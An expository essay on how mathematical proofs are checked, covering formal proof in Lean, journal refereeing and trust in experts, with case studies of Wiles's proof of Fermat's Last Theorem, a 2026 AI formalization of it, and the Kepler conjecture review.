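# Checking deep mathematics: why it takes years of training, and how to judge claims one cannot check

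## What it takes to check a mathematical proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from statements that mathematicians already accept. Once proved, the statement becomes a theorem that other mathematicians build on, so one mistake can undermine much later work. In principle, anyone can check a proof by reading it, since this requires no laboratory or data. In practice, only a small number of people trained in the field can check a research proof, and even they sometimes fail to settle whether it is right. Everyone else, including mathematicians in other fields, has to decide what to believe about a claim they cannot check. Computer programs have recently become able to confirm proofs that no person yet understands.

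### Informal and formal proof

The square root of 2 is irrational, which means that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The usual proof takes three lines.

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, a fraction in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and hence p is even.
2. Write p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and hence q is even.
3. Now 2 divides both p and q, so p/q was not in lowest terms after all. No such fraction exists.

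A trained reader goes through this without stopping. But line 1 goes from "p² is even" to "p is even" without explanation, and line 2 does the same for q. Both steps rely on a lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one: if p is a whole number and p² is even, then p is even. To prove it, suppose that p is odd. Then p = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and p² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd. So if p² is even, p cannot be odd and must be even.

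The lemma also takes for granted that every whole number is either even or odd and never both, and the main proof takes for granted that every fraction has a lowest form. An author writes an informal proof for trained readers and leaves out what they can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes everything out in a fixed logical language, with each step applying one rule from a fixed list, so that a program can check every step.

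People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which is software for both writing and checking them. The recent cases mostly involve Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013. Its kernel, a comparatively small piece of code, accepts or rejects each step. Faults elsewhere in the software shouldn't let a bad proof through, because every proof must pass the kernel. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, covers even and odd numbers and much more. People draw on it whenever they formalize a proof, which means turning an informal proof into a formal one. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist who spoke to The Indian Express in October 2026, warned that bugs in the kernel could let invalid reasoning through. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement is the claim people had in mind.

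### Why a research proof needs a trained checker

The proof about √2 needs only school arithmetic. A research paper differs from it in four ways, which together explain why checking such a paper takes years of training.

The most visible is the vocabulary. Each important noun in a research paper has a definition, the terms in that definition have definitions of their own, and so on down to what undergraduates learn. For one noun there is a rough measurement of how far down this goes. Peter Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in 2012, and his work with them helped to win him the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, in 2018. Buzzard, Commelin and Massot (2019), in *Formalising perfectoid spaces*, describe how they put the definition, and only the definition, into Lean. The layers run roughly as follows:

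- A perfectoid space is an adic space whose local pieces come from rings of a special kind, the perfectoid rings. (A ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply.)
- Mathematicians make an adic space by gluing model pieces together, and they construct each piece from a Huber pair.
- A Huber pair is a Huber ring together with a suitable smaller ring inside it, and a Huber ring is a ring with a notion of nearness that meets certain conditions.
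- The points of a model piece are valuations, which are ways of assigning a size to every element of the ring.
- Every open region of the space also carries a ring of its own, and that ring has to be complete, meaning that sequences which ought to converge do converge.

To show that these parts fit together, the team had to prove many theorems. The finished definition fills three short blocks of code, but according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), it took months of work and thousands of lines of Lean. At the end, the team had little beyond the definition. Their only example was the empty perfectoid space, which has no points, and even that took some effort. They thought that formalizing Scholze's results would take many person-decades with the technology of the time.

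The months are an imperfect measure of what a human reader has to learn. Some of the time went into struggles with the software, and a person can use a definition without seeing every detail under it. But the team also skipped a theorem that specialists rely on, which says that two natural ways of defining nearness on these spaces agree, because proving it in Lean would probably have taken months more. The choice of subject was not neutral either. Kevin Buzzard, in his part of *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), calls the project an attempt to market proof assistants to mathematicians, and describes it as translating the single line "Let X be a perfectoid space". Still, the layers of definitions don't come from Lean, and a graduate student has to learn the same ones to understand that line, which might well open a paper.

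Checking a proof also means filling in the steps it leaves out. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, points out that mathematicians accept such omissions because a proof with every detail would be too long for them to take in. What counts as a routine step depends on the reader. Greiffenhagen illustrates this with an old joke by the mathematician Ralph Boas, in which something Bohnenblust calls obvious is obvious, something Bochner calls obvious takes half an hour to work out, and something von Neumann calls obvious can be proved by a genius in three months.

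Formalization gives a way to estimate how much authors leave out. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal proof it comes from. Supplying one lemma lengthened the √2 proof by more than half. In a survey quoted in *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017), N. G. de Bruijn, who led work on an early formal language called Automath, put this factor at "something like 10 or 20". He thought it stayed constant through a whole book. Later figures vary widely. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) cites a usual range of 3 to 6 but reports 20 or more for one of its own proofs. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) estimates factors of about 25, 21 and 13 for three sets of results, and attributes them to intermediate arguments that the published proofs had not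 made explicit. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a factor slightly below 1, because earlier formal work supplied the background and good automation handled many of the small steps.

The factor is a loose measure of omitted reasoning because it falls when a library already holds the lemmas, rises when the formal style is wordy, and depends on whether one counts lines or symbols. Counting separate statements avoids some of these problems. Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions contains 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulae and perhaps twenty definitions in prose. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) compares these with about 1,362 declarations in a nearly finished formalization written by people, a ratio of about fourteen to one. A specialist reading Viazovska's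 proof supplies much of the difference from memory, which an outsider cannot do.

A checker also has to consider the results a proof cites from elsewhere. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston recalls learning as a graduate student that mathematicians may cite whatever their field generally accepts, without necessarily reading the papers in their own bibliographies. He found that people relied on some results with no known written source, and that people in the field knew some published theorems to be false, which an outsider could not learn from a library. In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) quote Thomas Hales on Frederick Almgren's 1,728-page proof of a fundamental theorem. Hales would have considered himself very fortunate to work through the proof in a year. He asks whether the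 reputations of the author and the editors are enough for him to cite it, and the readers of anyone who does cite it face the same question.

The fourth requirement, a sense of where errors tend to occur, may be the hardest to acquire. Suppose that each step of a proof has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A proof of n steps is then sound with probability 0.999ⁿ. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) notes that by about 700 steps, such a proof is more likely to contain an error than not. Reading every line with equal care is a poor way to catch these errors, because readers make mistakes too. Thurston argued that people are usually not very good at checking formal correctness but quite good at detecting weak points, because they think about the ideas and notice when an idea should not be able to do what the author wants. Noticing this takes long acquaintance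 with similar arguments, including ones that went wrong.

None of this carries over well from one field to the next. Thurston writes that specialists can read a typical 15- or 20-page paper in their subfield in a few hours or days, while mathematicians in neighboring subfields give up even on its basic concepts unless they learned them as graduate students. When he presented his own work at a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts would have needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow.

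### Checking compared with finding

People often say that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and this is true of formal proofs. A formal proof includes every step, so even if it took a century to find, a program can check it by comparing each step with the rules, without searching for missing arguments.

A paper omits steps, and the checker has to prove each one, so checking a paper involves finding proofs too. Ruling out a mistake can be harder still. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, argued that finding a mistake takes as much insight and luck as finding a proof, and that it may take decades. Greiffenhagen cites this as a reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who once wrote as though mathematicians discover proofs by insight and luck and their colleagues then simply check them.

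*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object, so at least one of the proofs was wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's work, though both had the skill and a strong motive to do so. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its result only after a third group obtained the American answer by a different method, and even then nobody had located the mistake.

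### What a journal referee does

Few published theorems have been checked with a proof assistant. Most are reviewed by a referee, a specialist whom a journal editor asks to report on a paper before accepting it. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people about refereeing, 87 of them journal editors, and collected more than 100 referee reports and related letters. Mathematics journals often rely on a single referee. The most prestigious ones tend to ask several people for a quick opinion on whether the result matters, and only then ask someone to check whether it is correct.

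Referees typically check a proof selectively rather than line by line. They tend to know which "key places" the argument depends on, and they examine those, along with anything that looks suspicious. They also know who the author is and take into account the author's record in that particular area. They rarely find an outright mistake. More often they cannot follow a passage and report a gap, a step that does not follow from what comes before it. The author then tries to fill the gap and often succeeds, but occasionally withdraws the paper. Nearly all the editors told Greiffenhagen that the author is chiefly responsible for correctness.

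When Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, only about half expected a referee to check every detail of a proof. Steven Krantz, in *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016), tells referees that they may leave details unchecked if they are confident of their opinion on the paper's correctness and importance. One practical reason, according to *Scholarly mathematical communication at a crossroads*, is that editors who really demanded a full check would scare their referees away. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, whom Geist and colleagues quote, thinks that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, because somebody just glances at the proofs and recommends publication.

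Nathanson describes finding mistakes in journals but doesn't count them. Greiffenhagen's sample leans towards highly ranked journals, so practice elsewhere is unlikely to be stricter than what his editors describe. Because referee reports are confidential, an outsider can't tell whether a published paper was scrutinised for a month or an afternoon. Greiffenhagen's interviewees still valued the process, and one said that it "adds a bit of certainty", which seems a fair estimate of how much assurance publication gives an outsider.

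### How people come to believe a proof

De Millo and two fellow computer scientists argued in 1979 that the certainty a referee does not supply comes from a social process. In their account, a proof is a message. Its author explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, circulates a draft if the colleague is interested and convinced, and then submits it. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms. Others generalize it, use it in further proofs, or connect it with another branch of mathematics, and each success makes the original more credible. Carl Friedrich Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law about prime numbers, and by 1979 more than fifty were known.

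They were criticizing program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software does what its designers intend. They imagined a programmer who feeds in 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of verification and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read those lines, so no community could discuss, simplify or reuse them, and people would have to take the word on blind faith. A commentary on *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, grants that the paper made excellent observations but objects that it compared a sensible engineering approach with only the most naive version of verification.

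Some of their argument has held up poorly. They cited the *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic, as proof that formalization is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, and they expected that almost no theorem would ever get a formal derivation. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls Mathlib this century's answer to the *Principia*, and The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 the company Anthropic said its Claude model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Their objection about reading has held up better. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so the check in this case depends on Lean's kernel and on the few people who compare the final statement with the theorem.

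Thurston thinks that mathematicians want human understanding, and that theorems are one means to it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, using a computer to work through a mass of cases. Thurston thinks the controversy that followed came from a continuing desire to understand and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. He offers his own early career as a warning. He proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style that few could follow. Within a couple of years people were advising students to stay out of the field, although many interesting questions were still open. He had given his colleagues answers when they wanted to be able to think about the subject themselves.

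Thurston had a stake in the debate. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes, he was replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had used his work as an example of mathematics developed ahead of its proofs. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from what satisfies him to what others need. This is a fair point, since people without his intuition rely more on written proofs, but it does not affect his claim that a correct proof can leave its readers wanting something more.

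Both accounts concern mathematicians. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) considers everyone else. Suppose an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a statement p. A layman, B, has none of these reasons and could not follow them, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B's belief in p is then rational, even though B's evidence concerns A's training and inquiry and adds nothing to the case for p itself. He also concludes, though many philosophers would disagree, that it can be irrational for a layman in this position to insist on thinking for himself, because he will usually end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

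Hardwig accepts some of the worry that deferring to experts makes people gullible. He says a layman may reasonably discount an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. When the best experts disagree, a layman who cannot rank them should suspend judgement if possible, though this leaves open whom to trust in practice. Hardwig adds that experts are in the same position for much of their working lives. He cites a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained, and he observes that most footnotes are appeals to authority. This fits what Thurston and Hales report from mathematics, where a specialist who cites Almgren's theorem relies on others for its 1,728-page proof.

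Hardwig says that a chain of trust has to end with someone who possesses the evidence, a condition that matters especially for the newest proofs. When a kernel accepts a proof that no person has followed, the chain ends with a program's output. The people closest to the proof can vouch for the software and the formal statement without being able to say why the theorem is true. Certification and understanding, which used to arrive more or less together, are then separate. A proof is certified once competent checkers, human or mechanical, have confirmed that it is correct. Understanding it means being able to explain why it works, adapt it, and say which parts of it matter.

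Checking a proof by computer can still help people understand it. The team that formalized the union-closed result found that rethinking definitions and steps for the computer helped them understand the proof better. But *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes mathematicians now using a Lean check to claim a theorem before anyone has written it up in a way that can be explained.

The short proof that √2 is irrational shows the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Someone can confirm that the proof is correct by checking its three lines and the lemma, without knowing whether the argument would also work for 3 or 4. Someone who understands the proof knows that this depends on the lemma. The lemma still holds for 3 (if 3 divides p², then 3 divides p), so the same argument shows that √3 is irrational. It fails for 4, because 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2, so the argument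 does not apply to √4, which is 2 and therefore rational.

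## Fermat's Last Theorem: a gap found by one referee

Fermat's Last Theorem, like the irrationality of √2, takes only school arithmetic to state. If n is a whole number greater than 2, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Pierre de Fermat wrote this in the margin of a book around 1637 and claimed to have a marvellous proof that the margin was too small to hold. Nobody has found that proof, though many people have offered others. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose model later formalized the theorem, a prize offered in 1908 brought in 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Anyone who heard of a new proof in June 1993 therefore had good reason to expect a mistake. The new proof came from Andrew Wiles, a number theorist at Princeton who had already settled a major conjecture in a neighbouring area. It did contain a mistake, and he needed about fifteen months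 to find a way round it.

### From an equation to a curve

The proof turns a solution of Fermat's equation into an elliptic curve, which here means a curve y² = f(x), where f is a cubic with three different roots.

1. Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It is enough to consider prime n from 5 upwards, because earlier mathematicians dealt with 3 and 4. Write down the curve y² = x(x + aⁿ)(x − bⁿ). Its cubic has roots −aⁿ, 0 and bⁿ. The distances between them are aⁿ, bⁿ and aⁿ + bⁿ, which equals cⁿ, so all three are perfect nth powers.
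2. In 1985 Gerhard Frey argued that so peculiar a curve could not be modular, a property explained below. Kenneth Ribet proved this in 1986, following ideas of Jean-Pierre Serre.
3. Wiles set out to prove that every semistable elliptic curve is modular. (Semistability limits how badly a curve can degenerate in arithmetic modulo a prime.) Frey's curve is semistable, so it would have to be both modular and not modular. Hence the solution in line 1 cannot exist.

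*A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, which Rubin and Silverberg wrote for non-specialists in late 1993, illustrates what "modular" means with the elliptic curve y² = x(x + 9)(x − 16). For a prime q, one counts the solutions of this equation modulo q, adds one for a "point at infinity", and subtracts the total from q + 1. For q = 7, 11 and 13 the results are 0, −4 and −2. Multiplying t by the factors (1 − tᵏ)(1 − t³ᵏ)(1 − t⁵ᵏ)(1 − t¹⁵ᵏ) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a series whose coefficients of t⁷, t¹¹ and t¹³ are also 0, −4 and −2, and the agreement continues for every larger prime. The series comes from a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. An elliptic curve is modular if some modular form matches it in this way for all but finitely many primes.

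Anyone can test more primes, but Wiles had to prove that every semistable curve has a match. He began with a weaker match, which compares only remainders after division by 3. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell supplies a modular form whose coefficients agree with the curve's numbers in this weaker sense. (For some curves the prime 3 does not work, and in May 1993 Wiles found a way to use 5 instead.) He then had to show that a curve with a weak match also has an exact one.

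For this he compared two rings. The ring R describes every way of refining the remainders that looks as if it could come from a modular form, and the ring T describes those that do. A natural map takes R onto T. If the map loses no information, every refinement that looks modular is modular, and so is the original curve. The gap appeared in this comparison, which is the central step of the proof.

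### What a reader has to know first

Rubin and Silverberg introduce the necessary ideas in roughly the order below. The last column is approximate, since courses differ between countries and universities.

| Idea | Use in the proof | Where students usually meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo a prime; groups, rings and fields | Counting solutions on a curve | First or second year of a mathematics degree |
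| Complex analysis | Defining modular forms | Second or third year |
| Galois groups, which describe symmetries among the roots of equations | Studying special points on the curve | Third year |
| Elliptic curves and p-adic numbers | Passing from remainders to exact values | Final year or master's |
| Modular forms and Hecke operators | Building T | Master's or early doctorate |
| Galois representations and their deformations | Building R | Doctoral courses in number theory |
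| Gorenstein rings and complete intersections | Testing whether R and T agree | Doctoral courses in algebra |
| Galois cohomology and Selmer groups | Measuring the size of R | Specialised doctoral study |
| Euler systems | Bounding that size | Research papers, in 1993 |

A good student might therefore spend seven or eight years at university before being ready to check the central step. Kevin Buzzard, who later helped to formalize perfectoid spaces in Lean, was a second-year graduate student when Wiles announced the proof. He recalls in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that he found the first of the three lectures completely incomprehensible, skipped the other two and went on holiday.

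### The bound that Wiles needed

Wiles wanted to show that R and T are the same, so he compared two numbers. The first, A, measures the size of R near a chosen point. The second, B, he could calculate from modular forms. A is never smaller than B, and Wiles proved that if A is also no larger than B, then R and T are the same.

So he needed an exact upper bound on A. If he had shown only that A is at most three times B, R could still have contained something that T did not, and the curve from Fermat's equation might have been there.

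Wiles showed that A is the size of a Selmer group, a finite group whose elements satisfy a condition at each prime. A few years earlier, Victor Kolyvagin had found a way to bound the size of such groups. His method uses a large family of auxiliary objects, each giving an equation that every element of the Selmer group must satisfy. With enough equations, the group can have only a few elements. The objects must also fit together across infinitely many sets of primes, and a family that does this is called an Euler system.

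Matthias Flach had published a construction that looked like the beginning of an Euler system for Wiles's problem. Wiles (1995), in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, recalls that he learned of it in August 1991, dropped his previous approach, and by autumn 1992 believed he had extended Flach's construction far enough. But his extension did not give the full family, so there were too few equations to prove the exact bound. The repaired proof later showed that the bound was true, so there was no counterexample to find, and the mistake could only be discovered by examining the construction.

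### The lectures and the referees

Wiles sketched the whole theory in three lectures in Cambridge on 21–23 June 1993 and ended by writing Fermat's theorem on the blackboard. No manuscript was publicly available. According to popular histories of the theorem, the journal divided his text of about 200 pages among six referees, and Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton, took the chapter containing the Euler system. Katz worked through it line by line that summer, with help from Luc Illusie in Paris, and emailed Wiles whenever he could not follow a step. Wiles could usually answer quickly. According to Anthropic's account, Katz sent a question that exposed the gap about two months into the checking.

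In his paper, Wiles says that questions from both Katz and Illusie led him to discover the problem, so neither of them gave him a refutation. This fits Greiffenhagen's finding that referees report gaps more often than outright mistakes. By the autumn Wiles considered the construction "incomplete and possibly flawed". In early December he announced that the calculation of the bound was "not yet complete as it stands", but that he expected to finish it soon with the ideas from his Cambridge lectures.

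Nobody objected at the lectures, even though they were part of a week-long workshop on closely related topics. Three lectures leave time to explain what an Euler system does and why a bound would follow from one, but not to construct one in enough detail for the audience to inspect each part. Wiles himself had believed in the construction for most of a year. Katz had answered many of his questions about Euler systems while he was working on the proof, yet the problem surfaced only after Katz had a written draft to read. It probably also mattered that the overall plan was good. The conclusion was right and the method had worked on similar problems, so there was little to alert the specialist's sense for weak points that Thurston described.

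Specialists could still trust much of the rest, because they could see which results used the missing bound. Rubin and Silverberg set this out while the gap was open. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on the unfinished calculation, as did the proof that all semistable curves are modular. Another of Wiles's theorems did not need it, and already gave infinitely many essentially different modular elliptic curves, where mathematicians had previously known only finitely many. The criterion comparing A and B was pure algebra and did not involve Euler systems. In *Galois representations and modular forms*, Ribet recalls lecturing on Wiles's methods before the repair, when Fermat's theorem was, as he puts it, still a conjecture, because the methods were plainly important.

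An outsider in July 1993 could not have judged any of this, but they could have asked who had read the complete argument. A handful of referees had started reading it. That was reason enough to wait, even with an excellent author and an impressed audience. The December announcement was also informative to someone who could not follow the mathematics, because Wiles named the missing calculation and other specialists could say which results depended on it.

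### The repair

Wiles first tried to repair the Euler system. His former student Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994. In the spring, frustrated, they began a different argument using the prime 2, but got stuck at the end of August. Taylor was still not convinced that the Euler system was beyond repair, so in September Wiles took one last look at it, partly to state the obstruction more precisely.

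On 19 September he saw how to revive the approach he had abandoned in 1991. It used extra primes, each leaving remainder 1 when divided by higher and higher powers of p, the prime he was working with. For each set of these primes there is a larger version of T. Wiles realised that by generalising some work by Ehud de Shalit, he could combine these larger rings into a single ring with a very simple structure. That structure implies that T is a complete intersection, roughly a ring defined by no more equations than expected. His older method had lacked this condition, and with it he could obtain the exact bound without an Euler system. He and Taylor spent the next few days checking the details.

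Some of the ingredients came from the failed attempt. Wiles noticed the special primes only in 1992, while extending Flach's work. In February 1994 Henri Darmon encouraged him to explain part of his older argument, and when Wiles lectured on it at Princeton, he switched to those primes almost without thinking. He paid no attention to Darmon's suggestion that he reconsider the argument itself.

The two manuscripts went out on 25 October, a long one by Wiles and a short one by Taylor and Wiles that supplied the crucial step. Rubin (1994) told other mathematicians about them in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem*, saying that the outline was similar to the one from Cambridge but the new argument was significantly simpler and shorter. Although a few people had had versions for weeks, he still advised caution "for a little while longer". The number theorist Gerd Faltings had by then found a further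 simplification, which is good evidence that someone other than Wiles and Taylor had understood the new step well enough to change it.

Both papers, 129 pages in all, appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in May 1995. Faltings (1995) points out in *The Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem by R.Taylor and A.Wiles* that the joint paper avoids the gap rather than closing it. The paper's acceptance is therefore not evidence of whether anyone could have completed the Euler system.

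### A formal proof in eleven days

By the 2020s number theorists had used and extended Wiles's methods for a generation. No one had formalized the proof, although mathematicians had formalized other large proofs, including one of the Kepler conjecture. In 2024 Buzzard began a five-year project at Imperial College London to formalize it in Lean, with about £1 million of public funding. He undertook to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and write an interactive document for exploring a modern version of the proof. He did not promise a complete formal proof within the five years.

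On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had formalized the whole theorem in eleven days in August. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel. The finished proof has about 13 million lines of Lean and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, says that people occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. But Claude followed a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization that covers the odd regular primes, a class of exponents that includes every odd prime below 37.

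The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used a platform called Prove2Me. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher with a group at Columbia University, built it with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), Peng and Chen's lab at Columbia. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* how the platform divides the work. It stores each theorem as a fixed statement, separate from any proof of it. An agent facing a hard theorem can prove it by assuming several easier statements, which then become open tasks for other agents. Once all of these have been proved, the harder theorem counts as proved too. The last open statement was proved on the evening of 17 August, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

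Agents on Prove2Me may write any intermediate statement, and some of Claude's were false. On the last morning, one agent found a counterexample to a lemma that another had reviewed and passed. The reviewer had argued a case it should have computed. That evening, an agent admitted that it had approved a different lemma after cancelling a map on the wrong side of an equation. Mathematicians commonly make such mistakes, and in a paper these might have gone unnoticed. In Lean, a false lemma cannot be proved, and the theorems that rely on it remain unproved. Wiles's missing Euler system would have shown up in the same way, as a statement that nobody could prove.

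The harder problem is checking that the computer has proved the right statement. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the formal statements with proofs matched their intended meaning. They want people to check the main goal, the definitions behind it and a few milestones by hand. To help people who cannot read Lean, an agent that has not seen the original translates the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check because it needs only whole numbers, powers and addition. If Claude had used an eccentric definition of a modular curve partway through, the proof could have been less useful, but the definition could not have changed the meaning of the final statement.

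Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so Anthropic rebuilt everything outside the platform as a single project and confirmed that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. A program called comparator checked that the final statement was the intended one, and nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel, accepted the whole proof. A second kernel is worth having because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug that let a bogus proof of the same theorem pass. Buzzard had spent two years on a rival effort and is about as well placed as anyone to find fault. He compiled the code himself and ran comparator on it, using a machine Anthropic gave him access to, and reported that "it checks out".

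### What the formal proof added

Buzzard says we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the formalization. He had already said he was 99.9% sure of the theorem, and he thinks most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he can tell, it follows the early literature faithfully and adds no new ideas.

For the theorem itself this seems right, though the formal check covered more than the referees did in the 1990s. They examined Wiles's manuscript, which relies on deep theorems by Langlands and Tunnell, Ribet, Barry Mazur and others. Claude had to prove everything it used from those theorems, down to the axioms. Buzzard speaks of thousands of pages of literature, which partly explains why the Lean code runs to about 100,000 lines for each page that Wiles and Taylor published. Much of the remaining length comes from some 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate and from duplication.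 By Claude's own count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of text elsewhere in the project.

Claude proved these older theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs, so a number theorist who relies on Ribet's full theorem, for example, still has to trust the published proof. The project's documentation warns against citing any of the special-case proofs as a formalization of the general result.

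Buzzard is much more enthusiastic about what the project means for other mathematics. He worries about parts of his own field where papers assume results that are "known to the experts", and he expects machines to identify exactly what those papers assume. If a program can formalize this much in eleven days, it may soon be able to check new research as it appears. Fermat's Last Theorem was a good test case because almost everyone already knew what the answer should be. It is less clear how well the method would work on a literature with serious errors, where an agent would have to tell a false theorem from a true one it had failed to prove.

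The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that Claude had done Buzzard's work for him in eleven days. Buzzard calls it naive to think he has nothing left to do, since he still has to contribute the definitions to Mathlib and plans to write the document for human readers. Anthropic published Claude's files without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and according to the documentation, nobody has refereed the files as mathematics. Someone who wants to know why the theorem is true would do better to read the 1995 exposition that Claude worked from.

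## The Kepler conjecture: referees who could not certify a proof

Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. Twelve referees studied it for years and found no errors, but gave up without being able to certify it. Much of the proof consisted of computer calculations, so they could not check it line by line, the way Nick Katz had worked through a chapter of Wiles's proof when he exposed the gap.

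The conjecture goes back to Johannes Kepler, who wrote in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. One can find the pyramid's density by cutting it into cubes with the centre of a ball at every corner and in the middle of every face. Eight cubes share each corner ball and two share each face ball, so a cube contains the equivalent of 8/8 + 6/2 = 4 balls. The balls touch along the diagonals of the faces, so each diagonal spans four radii. In a cube of side a, the diagonal has length a√2, so each ball has radius r = a√2/4. The balls therefore fill 4 × (4/3)πr³ / a³ = π/√18 of the cube, or about 74.05%.

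Carl Friedrich Gauss already knew that no packing with the regular, repeating pattern of a lattice is denser. The hard part was ruling out all the irregular ones.

### How the proof works

Some small clusters of balls are denser than the pyramid. If twelve balls touch a thirteenth at the corners of a regular icosahedron, the region nearer to the central ball than to any other is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball fills about 75.5% of it. Copies of this cluster do not fit together to fill space, so it is not a counterexample. But it rules out the most obvious proof, which would show that no ball fills more than 74.05% of its own region. Hales had to show that looser regions nearby always make up for the dense ones, which he did in three steps.

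1. Divide space into cells, chosen so that the conjecture follows from a statement about one ball and its near neighbours.
2. Draw the neighbours as a graph, with a dot for each ball and a line between balls that are close together. The graph of any counterexample would have to meet a long list of conditions. A computer search finds every graph that meets them, and in 1998 the list had about 5,000 entries.
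3. Take the graphs one at a time and show that no arrangement of balls with that graph is a counterexample.

In step 3, the computer shows that the distances and angles in a counterexample cannot satisfy all the inequalities they would have to. The exact inequalities are hard to work with, so Hales loosened them into linear ones, which a standard method called linear programming can handle. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a toy example. Suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x² and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. Then x + y is at least 6, but it should be at most 3. If the loosened system has no solution, neither does the original. If it does have a solution, the program splits the case into smaller ones and tries again. The 1998 proof needed about 100,000 of these linear programs.

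The argument also depends on many nonlinear inequalities that must hold at every point of some region. Testing points one by one cannot prove this, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results. Interval arithmetic avoids both problems by calculating with whole ranges of numbers and rounding them outwards. Suppose we want to prove that x is greater than arctan x for every x from 1 to 2. Over this range, arctan x lies between 0.785 and 1.108, so the difference x − arctan x is at least 1 − 1.108 = −0.108. This bound is negative, so it does not prove the inequality. If we split the range at 1.5, the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 in the lower half and at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392 in the upper half, so the inequality holds throughout. Hales's inequalities have up to six variables. With six, halving the range of each variable once turns one box into 64, and difficult boxes need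 many rounds of splitting.

### The review at the *Annals*

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked Hales to submit the proof. MacPherson had reason to be careful, because in 1993 Wu-Yi Hsiang had published a 100-page proof of the same conjecture in another journal. Hales published counterexamples to parts of it, and most mathematicians rejected it, though Hsiang stood by his paper. MacPherson appointed twelve referees; most journals use one to three. Gábor Fejes Tóth led them from Budapest. His father, László Fejes Tóth, had proposed the first detailed strategy for a proof in 1953 and had later suggested using computers.

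The referees did most of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University. They had to find out whether the programs did what the proof needed. Rerunning the programs would not have been enough, because a program with a mistake gives the same wrong answer every time. The code and data took up three gigabytes, far too much to inspect in full, so the referees made consistency checks, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step and studied the assumptions built into the code. Every specific claim they tested in detail was essentially correct.

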